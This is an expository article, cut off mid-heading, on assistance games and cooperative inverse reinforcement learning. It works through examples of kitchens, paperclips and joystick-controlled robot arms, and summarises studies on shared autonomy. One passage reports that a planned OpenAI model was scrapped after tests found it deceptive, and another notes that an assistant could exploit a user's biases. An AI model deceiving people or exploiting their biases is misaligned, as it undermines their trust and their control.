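# Formal models of humans guiding artificial agents toward shared objectives

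## What it means to make the human a player

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an artificial agent who work toward the same goal, which only the person knows at the start. The agent may be a robot, a piece of software or a chat assistant. It receives the same reward as the person, so it can earn reward only by helping, but it has to work out from the person's behaviour what would help. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and gave it that name, usually shortened to CIRL. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) reduces the setting to two cooperative agents with a common objective and unequal access to information.

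Engineers had built helpful machines long before the assistance game, and many of those machines learned from people. The assistance game adds to the mathematical model a person who makes their own choices, knowing that a machine is watching and will respond. Explaining what difference this makes requires some vocabulary from decision theory and game theory. A small example can illustrate all of it, in which a household robot has to fetch a drink for someone whose taste it does not know.

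### States, rewards and games

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, what is on the table, and whether the kettle has water in it. An *action* is something a decision-maker can do, such as filling the kettle. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens, high for the right drink and low for the wrong one. A *policy* is a rule that determines what a decision-maker does, given what it has observed. *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook survey (Murphy, 2024), defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

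These elements, together with the probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another, form a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. If the robot knew that the person wanted coffee, fetching it would be an MDP.

The robot cannot see the part of the state that describes the person's taste, so the problem becomes a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. The robot receives observations that depend on the state but don't fully reveal it, and a sensible policy has to take account of everything observed so far. The robot usually summarizes that history as a *belief*, a probability distribution over the things it cannot see. For example, based on the household's habits, it might assign a 70 percent chance to coffee and a 30 percent chance to tea. The *reward parameters*,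 written θ (theta), determine which outcomes earn reward. Here, θ is the person's taste.

An MDP with more than one decision-maker is called a *Markov game*. *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a definition in which each player has its own actions and reward function, and the next state depends on all the players' actions. The players in a game need not be rivals. In an assistance game, they have *common payoffs*, which means they always receive the same reward.

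### Reading a taste from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for good behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead infers the reward from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal or close to it. The inference depends on this assumption. If people didn't tend to reach for what they want, seeing someone reach for the coffee tin would not be evidence that they like coffee.

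Strict optimality is too brittle for this, because a single slip by the person would rule out the true taste for good. Researchers therefore often assume a person who is *noisily rational*, also called a Boltzmann-rational person, who picks an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(action | θ) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under θ)

The number β sets how reliably the person picks good actions. Lazarski and Fisac (2026) explain in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that someone with a β near zero chooses at random, while someone with a very large β takes only the best actions and chooses evenly among ties. A rule like this, which links what a person wants to what they do, is called a *human model*.

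In the kitchen example, the person can put either milk or a lemon on the table before the robot goes for the drink. Tea and coffee drinkers both value the milk at 2, but tea drinkers value the lemon at 1 and coffee drinkers value it at 0. With β = 2, a tea drinker puts out the lemon with probability exp(2) / (exp(4) + exp(2)), or about 0.119, and a coffee drinker does so with probability exp(0) / (exp(4) + exp(0)), or about 0.018.

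The robot sees a lemon. *Bayes' rule* tells it to multiply the prior probability of each taste by the probability of a lemon under that taste, and then to rescale so that the results sum to one:

- tea: 0.3 × 0.119 = 0.0357
- coffee: 0.7 × 0.018 = 0.0126
- new probability of tea: 0.0357 / (0.0357 + 0.0126) ≈ 0.74

A lemon was unlikely from either kind of person, but it was more than six times as likely from a tea drinker, and only that ratio matters for the robot's update. The robot's belief that the person wants tea rises from 30 to 74 percent, so it fetches tea.

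If β = 1, meaning the person chooses more carelessly, the two lemon probabilities become 0.269 and 0.119, the belief in tea rises only to 49 percent, and the robot fetches coffee. The person's behaviour and the prior are the same in both calculations, so the robot's choice of drink changes only because the designer made a different guess about how carefully people choose. Every model that learns from behaviour depends on such a guess.

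### Three places for the human

The calculation leaves open where the person stands in relation to the robot's own decision problem. There are three common answers.

In classic inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the person is a source of data rather than a player. The person makes drinks, the robot records what happens, and an algorithm fits a reward function to the recording. (Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits a reward model to people's judgements of an AI system's outputs, usually treats people the same way.) Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in using this approach to build helpful machines. The first is that a robot that watches someone head for the coffee every morning and adopts the inferred reward as its own will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of earning reward for the human and having it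 learn what that reward is. The second, more fundamental flaw is that IRL relies on the assumption that the demonstrator does the task efficiently, and making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and point out where the spare beans are, and a good pupil would ask what the odd button is for, but passive recording doesn't allow for either.

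A second approach includes the person in the model but treats them as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a 2014 model by Fern and co-workers in which the goal is a hidden part of the state, so the robot faces a POMDP. The robot can plan ahead and can take an action because of what it will reveal, which a robot working from an old recording cannot do. The person's policy may respond to the robot's actions, but it is fixed as part of the model rather than chosen by anyone within it.

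In an assistance game, the human is a player, and solving the game means finding a policy for the human as well as the robot. According to Lazarski and Fisac, the person may choose an action partly for its direct usefulness and partly for its influence on the robot.

The kitchen example shows how much this can matter. Both players earn the value of whatever the person puts on the table, plus 5 points if the robot brings the right drink. A policy for the person assigns milk or lemon to each taste, and a policy for the robot assigns a drink to each thing the robot may see on the table. A *best response* is the policy that earns the most when the other player's policy is fixed.

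A person who acts as though no robot were there always chooses milk, because it is the better choice for either taste. The robot learns nothing from this choice, so its best response is to bring coffee, the more likely preference. The expected reward is 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.5. In two other arrangements, the lemon serves as a signal.

| Person's policy | Robot's policy | Expected shared reward |
|---|---|---|
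| Milk for either taste | Always coffee | 5.5 |
| Lemon for coffee, milk for tea | Coffee on seeing a lemon, tea on seeing milk | 5.6 |
| Lemon for tea, milk for coffee | Tea on seeing a lemon, coffee on seeing milk | 6.7 |

In every row each policy is a best response to the other, so neither player can do better by changing alone. Only the last row is the *optimal policy pair*, the two policies that together earn the highest expected shared reward. In that row the tea drinker gives up one point by putting out the less useful item and gains five, because the robot now brings tea. The rules include no bonus for teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in CIRL generally, the human has an incentive to teach and the robot to learn because both receive the same reward.

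Whether the tea drinker can use the signal still depends on the β the robot assumes. If it assumes β = 2, it brings tea when it sees a lemon, so the tea drinker can get tea by putting one out on purpose, even though the robot interprets the lemon as an unintended effect of their taste. If it assumes β = 1, it brings coffee whatever is on the table.

### The case for two agents

Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) argue for the third arrangement in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, a paper for CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. They study software that helps its users, such as recommendation engines, adaptive menus, or an email client that sorts an inbox by guessing which messages are urgent. They begin with an assistant that doesn't treat the user as an agent. It can still learn what reward an action tends to earn in a given state, but it treats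 the user as part of its environment, or "absorbed in the world", as they put it.

This creates two problems. First, standard algorithms for solving an MDP typically have guarantees only if the probabilities of each outcome of a given action stay fixed, and these can change as users learn. Once the tea drinker discovers that the robot responds to lemons by bringing tea, lemons appear far more often, and a robot that estimated their frequency in the first month has the wrong estimate. Second, it is hard to tell who deserves the credit for a good result, because a bad assistant can look good when its user has learned to work around it. If the tea drinker makes a pot before the robot arrives, everyone in the house has the right drink and the robot appears to have made no mistakes.

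Gori and colleagues argue that an assistant can do better if it represents the user as a second agent. It can then coordinate with the user's actions instead of treating them as noise, and allow for what the user doesn't know. It can also sort new users into types, such as novices and experts, to predict their behavior, and infer intent by Bayes' rule, as the robot did with the lemon. They expect this to lead to faster learning and better final performance. They base that expectation on the structure of the model, which they illustrate with two worked examples and a software library called CoopIHC.

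Modeling the human as a player requires more computation. The general model is the *partially observable stochastic game*, in which each player sees only part of the state and may have its own reward. Solving one is often intractable, so in practice researchers fix one player's policy. If they assume they know the user's policy, designing the assistant becomes a single-agent problem again. If they fix the assistant's policy instead, they get a model of how a user would adapt to it. The full game remains only when both policies are unknown. The second and third places for the human are therefore closer in practice than the argument for two agents might suggest, and much working software will fall in the second.

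Gori and colleagues define the best assistance as a best response, meaning the assistant's policy that earns the user the most given the user's policy. If a person always puts out milk, the best assistance in this sense is to bring coffee, for 5.5 points. The remaining 1.2 points are unavailable unless the person also changes policy.

They also depart from assistance games by letting the two players' rewards differ, although they grant that a shared objective is the natural reading of assistance. Their reasons are that an assistant usually cannot observe the user's reward directly and might reasonably weigh the long term more heavily than a short-sighted user does. This makes the model more realistic, but an assistant that corrects for short-sightedness acts on somebody's judgement about which of the user's wishes should count. Assistance games leave that judgement out of the model because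 both players share one payoff.

### Employers, employees and robots

Economists have long studied a pair that looks much the same. In the *principal–agent problem* an employer, the principal, sets incentives so that an employee, the agent, will act in ways that profit the employer. It goes wrong in familiar ways: pay a salesman by the sale and he may sell things that customers send back. (The word "agent" is a trap here. In AI it means anything that perceives and acts, with no suggestion of acting on someone else's behalf.)

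Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish assistance games from the economist's problem of motivating an employee. An employee has their own desires, which the employer has to align with the firm's goals. In an assistance game, the robot's payoff is the human's payoff by definition, and the two players differ only in what they know. If designers could write down the correct reward function, they could simply program it in. The remaining problem is how to tell the robot what one wants, rather than how to motivate it.

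This is a strong assumption. It means the designers have managed to give the machine the objective "maximise this person's reward, whatever that turns out to be". Whether a particular training method produces such a machine is an empirical question, which analysing the game cannot answer.

### Why the machine should be unsure

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the inventors of CIRL, has given the best-known argument for building machines this way. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* calls the usual approach, in which people define an objective and the machine optimises it, the "standard model". This approach worked on chessboards and in laboratories, but in the wider world people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. A more capable machine will pursue a wrong objective more effectively, even guarding against anyone who might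 interfere. Russell's everyday example is social media, where an algorithm told to maximise clicks can find what people like, but can also shift their tastes until their clicks become easier to predict.

Russell proposes instead that the machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of evidence about them.

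A robot's uncertainty about what a person wants changes its behavior only if more evidence may arrive. Russell grants that if nothing can ever resolve the uncertainty, averaging over it gives an equivalent definite objective. For example, a robot that gives coffee a 70 percent chance and tea 30 percent, with 5 points for the right drink, acts exactly like a robot that is certain coffee is worth 3.5 points and tea 1.5. But when more evidence may arrive, the robot with the averaged objective still fetches coffee and has no use for the lemon on the table, while the uncertain robot has a reason to look at the table first. For Russell, the essential difference between the two designs is that the uncertain robot keeps getting information about people's preferences while it runs.

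Russell made a similar point publicly in October 2026. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of his interview with the technology outlet The Information, he called perfect alignment unattainable and regretted having adopted the term "alignment" in 2014. He complained that the term leads people to conclude that a machine is safe only if it knows exactly what they want. He also rejected the idea that alignment is done once, after which the system can run by itself. These remarks are consistent with assistance games, in which the robot can be useful even if its belief never settles on a single θ.

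The event that prompted the interview is harder to describe as an assistance game. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that OpenAI had just scrapped the model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. A robot in an assistance game can be badly wrong about the drink, but the payoffs give it no goals of its own, so it has no reason to deceive the person in pursuit of them. Better inference about θ would not fix a system that was never maximising the person's reward. The remedy Russell urged in the interview was mandatory state certification before release, like the certification airliners must pass.

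## A robot arm steered by joystick

In some of the earliest mathematical models of assistance, the person has a hidden goal and a fixed way of pursuing it. These single-agent models are simple enough to run on a real robot arm many times a second.

### A goal hidden in the state

Alan Fern and co-workers presented one such model in 2007. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, give the full account of it under the name *hidden-goal Markov decision process*. It consists of:

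- a set of states and a finite set of possible goals
- a set of actions for the person and another for the assistant, which usually includes doing nothing
- the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another
- a reward for each action, which depends on the goal
- the person's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state for each goal
- a starting distribution over states and another over goals

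The person has one goal throughout each episode, and the person and the assistant take turns acting. The assistant sees the state and all the person's actions but never the goal, which corresponds to θ. The person's policy doesn't have to be good.

In one of the test cases, a person moves a character around a grid of 49 squares to fetch wood, food or gold. A door separates each pair of neighbouring squares, and the person uses one action to open a door. The assistant can open one door after each of the person's actions.

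Fern and Tadepalli (2010) proved in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* that finding the best policy for the assistant's POMDP is PSPACE-complete, even though only the goal is hidden and it never changes. This puts the problem among the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The result holds even if every action has only one possible outcome.

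The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The person secretly picks one clause of a formula, and the two players take turns setting the formula's variables to true or false. The assistant earns a reward if the secret clause ends up true. The person sets variables at random, so the assistant learns nothing about the clause from their moves. It can be sure of the reward only if it has a strategy that makes every clause true whatever the person does. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

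### Why a short-sighted rule does well

People who want something rarely act at random, and Fern and Tadepalli call the cases in their proof "quite pathological". They therefore studied a narrower model in which each of the person's actions has a matching *helper action*, such as opening a door the person is about to walk through. The person always accepts help that suits the goal and loses nothing by ignoring help that doesn't. Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete, but a very simple policy has a guarantee.

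The simple policy keeps a list of the goals that are consistent with everything the person has done. At each turn it offers the help that would suit the goals with the largest total starting probability. If the person refuses, the goals removed from the list account for at least half of the remaining probability. A goal with starting probability p can therefore stay on the list through at most log₂(1/p) refusals. With 16 equally likely destination folders on a computer, for example, the assistant offers at most four wrong shortcuts, however deep the folders lie. The average number of wrong offers is at most the entropy of the starting distribution, a standard measure of the assistant's initial uncertainty.

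For the general model, Fern and colleagues used a related rule that calculates how good each assistive action would be if the assistant knew the goal, then averages the results using the assistant's current belief. They tested it on the grid of doors with 12 graduate students. Two versions of the rule cut the number of actions by 55 and 51 percent. Opening doors at random would have cut it by 25 percent. An assistant that knew the goal would have cut it by only 78 percent, because the person always had to open the first door. In simulations, searching three steps ahead increased the reduction from 54 to 62 percent, but also increased the time per decision from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds.

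### Helping before the goal is clear

A person with a motor impairment may use a joystick to control a robot arm. The joystick moves in two dimensions and the arm in six, so the person has to switch between three control modes, and picking up one piece of food can take a lot of work. In *shared autonomy*, the robot infers from the joystick what the person is reaching for and adds its own motion.

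In the usual method, the robot predicted a single goal and, once it was confident enough, blended its own command with the person's. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) instead treated the problem as a POMDP with a hidden goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) developed the method further and tested it on a feeding task.

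The model uses costs, which are negative rewards. At each moment the person pushes the joystick, and the robot observes the push before choosing a motion. The robot models the person with a version of the noisily rational rule, in which the probability of a push falls exponentially with the cost it adds to the best route to the goal. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief over goals from the pushes. It leaves its own motion out of this calculation because otherwise it would drift toward the cup it rated as likely, count the drift as evidence, and become steadily more certain of its guess.

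Solving this POMDP exactly is out of reach, because positions and motions vary continuously. *Hindsight optimisation* replaces the exact solution with an average:

expected cost of a motion = Σ over goals of (belief in the goal × cost of the motion if that were the goal)

The cost for each goal includes the cost of the motion and the lowest possible cost of continuing for a robot that knows the goal. An exact solution would need a single policy that works well while the goal is still uncertain. Hindsight optimisation assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step, so its estimates of the remaining cost are never too high and often too low. Fern and colleagues' averaging rule makes the same assumption.

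Suppose two cups stand on a table, each four steps ahead of the robot's hand. One is two steps to the left and the other two steps to the right. The hand moves one step at a time, never diagonally, and each unit of time carries a penalty of 1. The robot assigns each cup a 50% probability of being the one the person wants.

| Robot's next move | Total cost if the left cup is the goal | Total cost if the right cup is the goal | Expected total cost |
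|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Left | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Right | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Stay still | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Moving forward is best, so the robot can help without knowing which cup the person wants. A robot that waits for 80 percent confidence wastes a unit of time at every turn by staying still. After four steps forward, the hand is level with the cups and no motion helps with both. At 50/50, moving left, moving right and staying still all have an expected cost of 3. If the belief in the left cup rises to 60 percent, the expected cost of moving left falls to 2.8, making it the best choice. The real arm moves smoothly, so its help toward a cup grows gradually with its belief in that cup.

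### Two studies with joysticks

Javdani and colleagues first compared their method, hindsight optimisation, with blending on a simple task. Ten people with experience in robotics used each method to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with hindsight optimisation and moved the joystick less, but felt less in control. They tended to prefer blending, though not to a statistically significant degree, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), where 4 was neutral. One person was faster after some practice but still didn't like "feeling it has a mind of its own".

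For the second, harder task, Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people aged 19 to 59 to line up a fork, held by a commercially available assistive arm, above one of three bites of food. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: the joystick alone, blending, hindsight optimisation, and a fully autonomous robot that chose the bite itself.

Hindsight optimisation led to more successful attempts than blending or the joystick alone, though its advantage over blending only just reached significance (p = 0.0498). It was also clearly faster than either and needed less joystick movement and fewer mode switches. Eight of the 22 people in the analysis never switched modes while using it. Blending did no better than the joystick alone on success, time or mode switches. Its predictor took 29.4 seconds on average to predict the goal confidently, and it gave help only 31 percent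 of the time. The hardest part of the task was turning the fork to point downward, which came at the start and was the same for every bite, so the useful motion didn't depend on the goal, as with the two cups.

People ranked hindsight optimisation above blending this time. The fully autonomous robot was the fastest, but one person complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". Rankings of hindsight optimisation and the joystick alone did not differ significantly.

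The study also exposed a weakness in the model. The camera sometimes gave a slightly wrong position for a bite, and when people tried to correct the fork, the robot kept pulling it back to that position. The robot's belief covered which bite the person wanted but not where the bites were, so it could not use the person's corrections to fix the position.

### Goals that nobody listed

Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace shared control back more than 40 years and count hundreds of new methods a year. Much of the later work drops one or more of the POMDP's assumptions. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists three, that the set of goals, the person's policy, and the way the world responds to actions are all known, and proposes a learning method that relaxes them. *SAPS* (2026) blends joystick input with a large pretrained model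 that maps images and language to robot actions.

The fixed list of goals is a serious restriction in a real kitchen. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), Fu, Xu and colleagues use a language model to propose goals as the scene changes, such as "put food in the oven" once the oven is open. The robot then does the usual Bayesian update on the person's joystick movements to estimate which of these goals they have. If the movements fit none of them, the robot leaves the person in full control. In a study with 12 people, the system took about as long as the joystick alone and succeeded about as often, but people spent less of that time steering, and 11 of the 12 liked it best.

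Yet this system helps only when it assigns one goal a probability above 80 percent. Even then, its command gets a weight of only 10 percent, so the person can always override it. With the two cups, it would do nothing until the person's movements favoured one of them. Averaging over goals helps when the goals share some useful motion, but opening an oven and wiping a plate may share none.

### No questions and no teaching

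Hindsight optimisation never accepts extra cost to learn the goal. Suppose the hand is level with the two cups, the robot's belief is still 50/50, and the person has let go of the joystick. The robot can ask which cup to fetch, at a cost of 1.5, which brings the total cost of fetching the cup to 3.5. If it doesn't ask, its best option is to go to one cup and turn back if that is the wrong one. This costs either 2 or 6, an average of 4, so the robot should ask. But hindsight optimisation assumes the robot will know the goal right after its next move, so it puts the expected cost of moving left at only 3, and the robot never asks.

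Javdani and colleagues accept this limit. They expect people to keep using the joystick, which provides information without the robot having to seek it. To gather more deliberately, the robot would have to move to where people with different goals would push the joystick in the most different directions. They cite earlier findings that people get frustrated when a machine treats them as an oracle. Others have built robots that do seek this information. *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020) notes that the benefit depends closely on how well the robot infers intent. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the robot plans several moves ahead and steers the person toward points where different goals call for different next actions, while balancing this against progress on the task. With the two cups, moving forward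 leads to such a point, so hindsight optimisation gets the information without planning to.

The other limit is that the modelled person acts as though the robot weren't there. From the starting position, someone who wants the left cup can reach it in six steps whether they first push forward or left, so the human model gives the two pushes the same probability. A forward push is equally likely for either cup and leaves the robot's belief at 50/50. A left push adds two steps to the route to the right cup, so someone who wants that cup is e² ≈ 7.4 times less likely to make it, and the robot's belief in the left cup rises to 88 percent. Pushing left first would make the goal clearer to the robot without lengthening the route, but a person whose behaviour is fixed has no reason to prefer it.

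Real people do adapt to the robot. In the grasping study, one person stopped steering in one direction because the robot always moved that way toward all three objects. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues displayed the robot's belief about the goal as percentages on a screen and found that people gave fewer commands when they could see it. They then changed the human model so that pushing toward a goal takes more effort the higher the probability the robot already assigns to it. Under this model, letting go of the joystick is evidence that the displayed guess is right. Twelve people doing kitchen tasks needed fewer commands with the new model than with Javdani and colleagues' method, whether or not that method included the display.

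A robot can also show its belief about a person's goal by how it moves. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an arm exaggerate its path toward the object it had inferred as the target, so that people could tell it wasn't heading for a neighbouring one. Fifteen people used 27 percent less joystick effort, although the task took 12 percent longer. The experiments didn't test what happens when the robot is confident about the wrong target, and Liu and colleagues warn that an assertive motion could then be harder to resist.

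### People with unknown biases

A person may depart from the human model in ways the designer didn't foresee. Designers can fit the model to recorded behaviour, but a new user may have different habits. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022), the assistant infers a person's biases and reward together during a single task.

Their assistant mostly gives advice and lets the person act. In the human model, the person first picks an action by the noisily rational rule and then considers the suggestion. The better the suggestion looks compared with their own choice, the more likely they are to switch, but they judge both through their biases. In one task, someone plans a day trip from a list of 100 attractions, and about half the simulated people refuse to consider anything more than 500 metres from their current route. If such a person turns down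 a museum across town, they may dislike museums or they may be anchored to the route. Suggesting a nearby museum would help show which. Unlike hindsight optimisation, the assistant's planning method can take this into account, because it values advice partly for what the person's response will reveal.

In a second task, simulated managers stocked three products over 50 rounds, and each systematically over- or underestimated demand. De Peuter and Kaski ran it 20 times. Managers scored 123.7 on average without help and 185.5 with advice. An assistant that watched the manager for a while, inferred both reward and bias, and then took over scored 165.6. A machine that was given the true reward and made every decision itself scored 187.6, so advice came very close to the best result available. Assistants that assumed a particular bias, or none, did worse than the one that inferred it.

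The people in these experiments were simulated with the same human model the assistant used, except that the assistant had to infer some of the model's values. De Peuter and Kaski didn't test what happens when the model is wrong, and they doubt that anyone could write a perfect one for real people. They also cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone isn't always enough to tell people's goals from their biases. Advice offers some protection because a person can ignore a bad suggestion, but an assistant that knows someone's biases well could exploit them to weaken that person's control. The simulated person responds to advice but follows a fixed policy, and never acts in order to teach the assistant.

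## A game of paperclips and staples in which the human teaches

In an assistance game, unlike the joystick models, the human can have a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human wants paperclips and staples in some proportion that a robot doesn't know. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes a much larger batch. The human's two items are worth little, but they are the robot's only evidence of what to make.

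### The definition

A CIRL game is a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs, written as M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. Its parts are:

- S, the set of world states, which both players can see
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions available to the human and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters θ
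- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the shared reward function
- P₀(s₀, θ), the starting distribution over states and reward parameters
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count

The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions. They then receive the same reward and see each other's actions, and the next state is drawn from T. θ stays the same throughout. The robot's policy can use the history of states and actions, but not past rewards, which could reveal θ. The human's policy can use the same history as well as θ. A conference reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found it strange that people should know the distribution their own preferences came from, and suggested interpreting P₀ as the robot's initial belief.

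In the office game, the state records how many paperclips and staples the human owns and the current round. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The human can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot can make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. The players take turns, so the robot's action has no effect in the first round and the human's has no effect in the second.

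Only the human's supplies count, so the robot gains nothing by collecting staples for itself, unlike the earlier robot, which learned to seek coffee for itself. Watching the human changes the robot's belief about θ but not its objective.

### Working out the equilibrium

Suppose the human ignores the robot and makes whichever two items are worth more. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes the human behaves this way, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call *demonstration by expert*. The human makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if θ is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, all three options are worth the same, and the human makes one of each.

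The robot gets no evidence beyond the two items it sees, so its best choice is to act as though θ were equal to its average under the robot's current belief. After two staples, θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so its average is 0.25. Ninety staples are then worth 67.5 on average, while 50 of each item are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips after seeing two paperclips. If it sees one of each, it infers that θ is 0.5. It then makes 50 of each, because they are worth 50, while 90 of either kind are worth only 45.

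This is ordinary IRL, and it is the robot's best response to an expert. But a human who knows how the robot will respond is really choosing among three totals:

| Human makes | Robot then makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Staples and the mixed batch are equally good when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. Paperclips and the mixed batch are equally good when 92θ = 51, which gives θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Between those values, the human does best by making one of each.

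At θ = 0.49, for example, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so the human loses 0.02 by choosing the mixed pair. That choice leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9, which is a gain of 4.1.

The robot has no reason to change its policy in response. One of each now means that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, but the average is still 0.5, so 50 of each is still the best batch. Each policy is therefore a best response to the other, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this pair, which does not include the expert's policy, is also the optimal one. This proves their theorem that a human facing a robot that uses IRL may do better by breaking the robot's assumption.

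### How much the teaching is worth

When every θ is equally likely, the expert and the robot earn an average of 69, while the teaching human and the same robot earn about 69.27. This 0.4 percent gain is enough to prove the theorem, but it is not evidence that teaching matters much in practice, because the theorem requires only one game in which the expert's policy is not the best response.

The gain is small because the robot can already infer nearly everything it needs from the expert's two items. If the robot ignored the human and always made 50 of each, the average would be 51.5. If it knew θ, the average would be about 69.28. Teaching closes about 98 percent of the tiny gap between the expert's average and that figure. The gap exists only for values of θ near the middle, which make up 11 percent of the range, and teaching adds an average of 2.5 points there.

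The example also depends on what the robot can make. If it could make only 45 of each instead of 50, the middle row of the table would be worth 46, and the human would never gain by making one of each. A reviewer asked whether the result came from giving the two players different abilities. In this game it does, though the navigation experiment below shows that teaching also helps when both players have the same moves.

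### One planner in place of two players

A game with three options for each player can be worked through by hand, but larger games need an algorithm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the optimal policy pair for any CIRL game amounts to solving a POMDP, which has only one decision-maker.

The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees what both players see, the world state and all past actions, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. In the office game the rule might be "two staples below 0.446, two paperclips above 0.554, otherwise one of each". The human then takes the action that the rule assigns to their own θ. This method comes from control theory, where *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) describes it for any number of controllers that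 share some of their information.

The translation loses nothing, because the coordinator can reproduce any policy pair by issuing the actions and rules that the pair implies, and the players can reproduce any coordinator by working out what it would have told them. Each of the coordinator's hidden states combines a world state with a value of θ, so there are |S| · |Θ| hidden states. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a cooking game in which a human wants either a sandwich (two portions of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomato). The counter can hold zero, one or two portions of each ingredient, which gives 27 world states, and the two recipes bring the number of hidden states to 54.

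In any POMDP, the current belief is an adequate summary of everything observed so far. The coordinator sees the world state, so its belief only has to cover θ. The robot sees everything the coordinator sees and can compute the same belief. So there is always an optimal policy pair in which the robot acts only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the human acts on those and θ. The human can use the robot's belief because it follows from events they both saw.

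The general problem of two cooperating players with private information, called a *decentralised POMDP*, is much harder. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) prove in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that it is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. The worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time, compared with exponential time for exact POMDP methods.

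In their proof, each player privately receives, one bit at a time, the coordinates of a square on a large grid, and then names a tile to place there. Both lose a point if the two tiles break the rules of a tiling puzzle. The game is hard because neither knows the other's square, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they have agreed in advance on a tiling of the entire grid. Forty steps are enough to specify two squares on a grid of about a million, so even a short game can require the players to solve a very large puzzle.

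In a decentralised POMDP, each player may have to keep track of what the other has seen and what the other believes about them. In a CIRL game, the only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start and which never changes. The human therefore already has all the robot's information, and the robot has to infer only θ.

### The cost of listing every rule

The coordinator has few hidden states but many actions. Each action combines a move for the robot with a rule for the human, and there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| possible rules. In the cooking game, each player can prepare one of three ingredients or do nothing, so with two recipes there are 4² = 16 rules and 64 actions. With ten recipes, there would be more than four million actions.

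Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid listing the rules. POMDP algorithms commonly plan backwards from the last step, so each plan they evaluate for the robot already specifies how it will respond to each possible human action. Because the human knows both the state and θ, the algorithm can calculate what each action would be worth to a human with a given θ, and from that what that human would do. It then has to search only over the robot's actions, of which the cooking game has four.

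The result is still optimal, and exact solutions came several orders of magnitude faster. The original reduction guaranteed an optimal robot only if the human was perfectly rational. The faster method also works for a human who makes mistakes, provided that their choices depend on the value of each action given the robot's plan, as they do under the noisily rational rule.

In the solution to the cooking game, a human who wants soup starts with tomatoes, because the sandwich has none. If the human starts with bread, the robot concludes that they want a sandwich, even though both recipes need bread. Either meal is then ready in two rounds. Even with this saving, Lazarski and Fisac consider the planning too slow to run while a robot is working with someone, so they turn to level-by-level reasoning about the partner instead.

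### Agreeing beforehand

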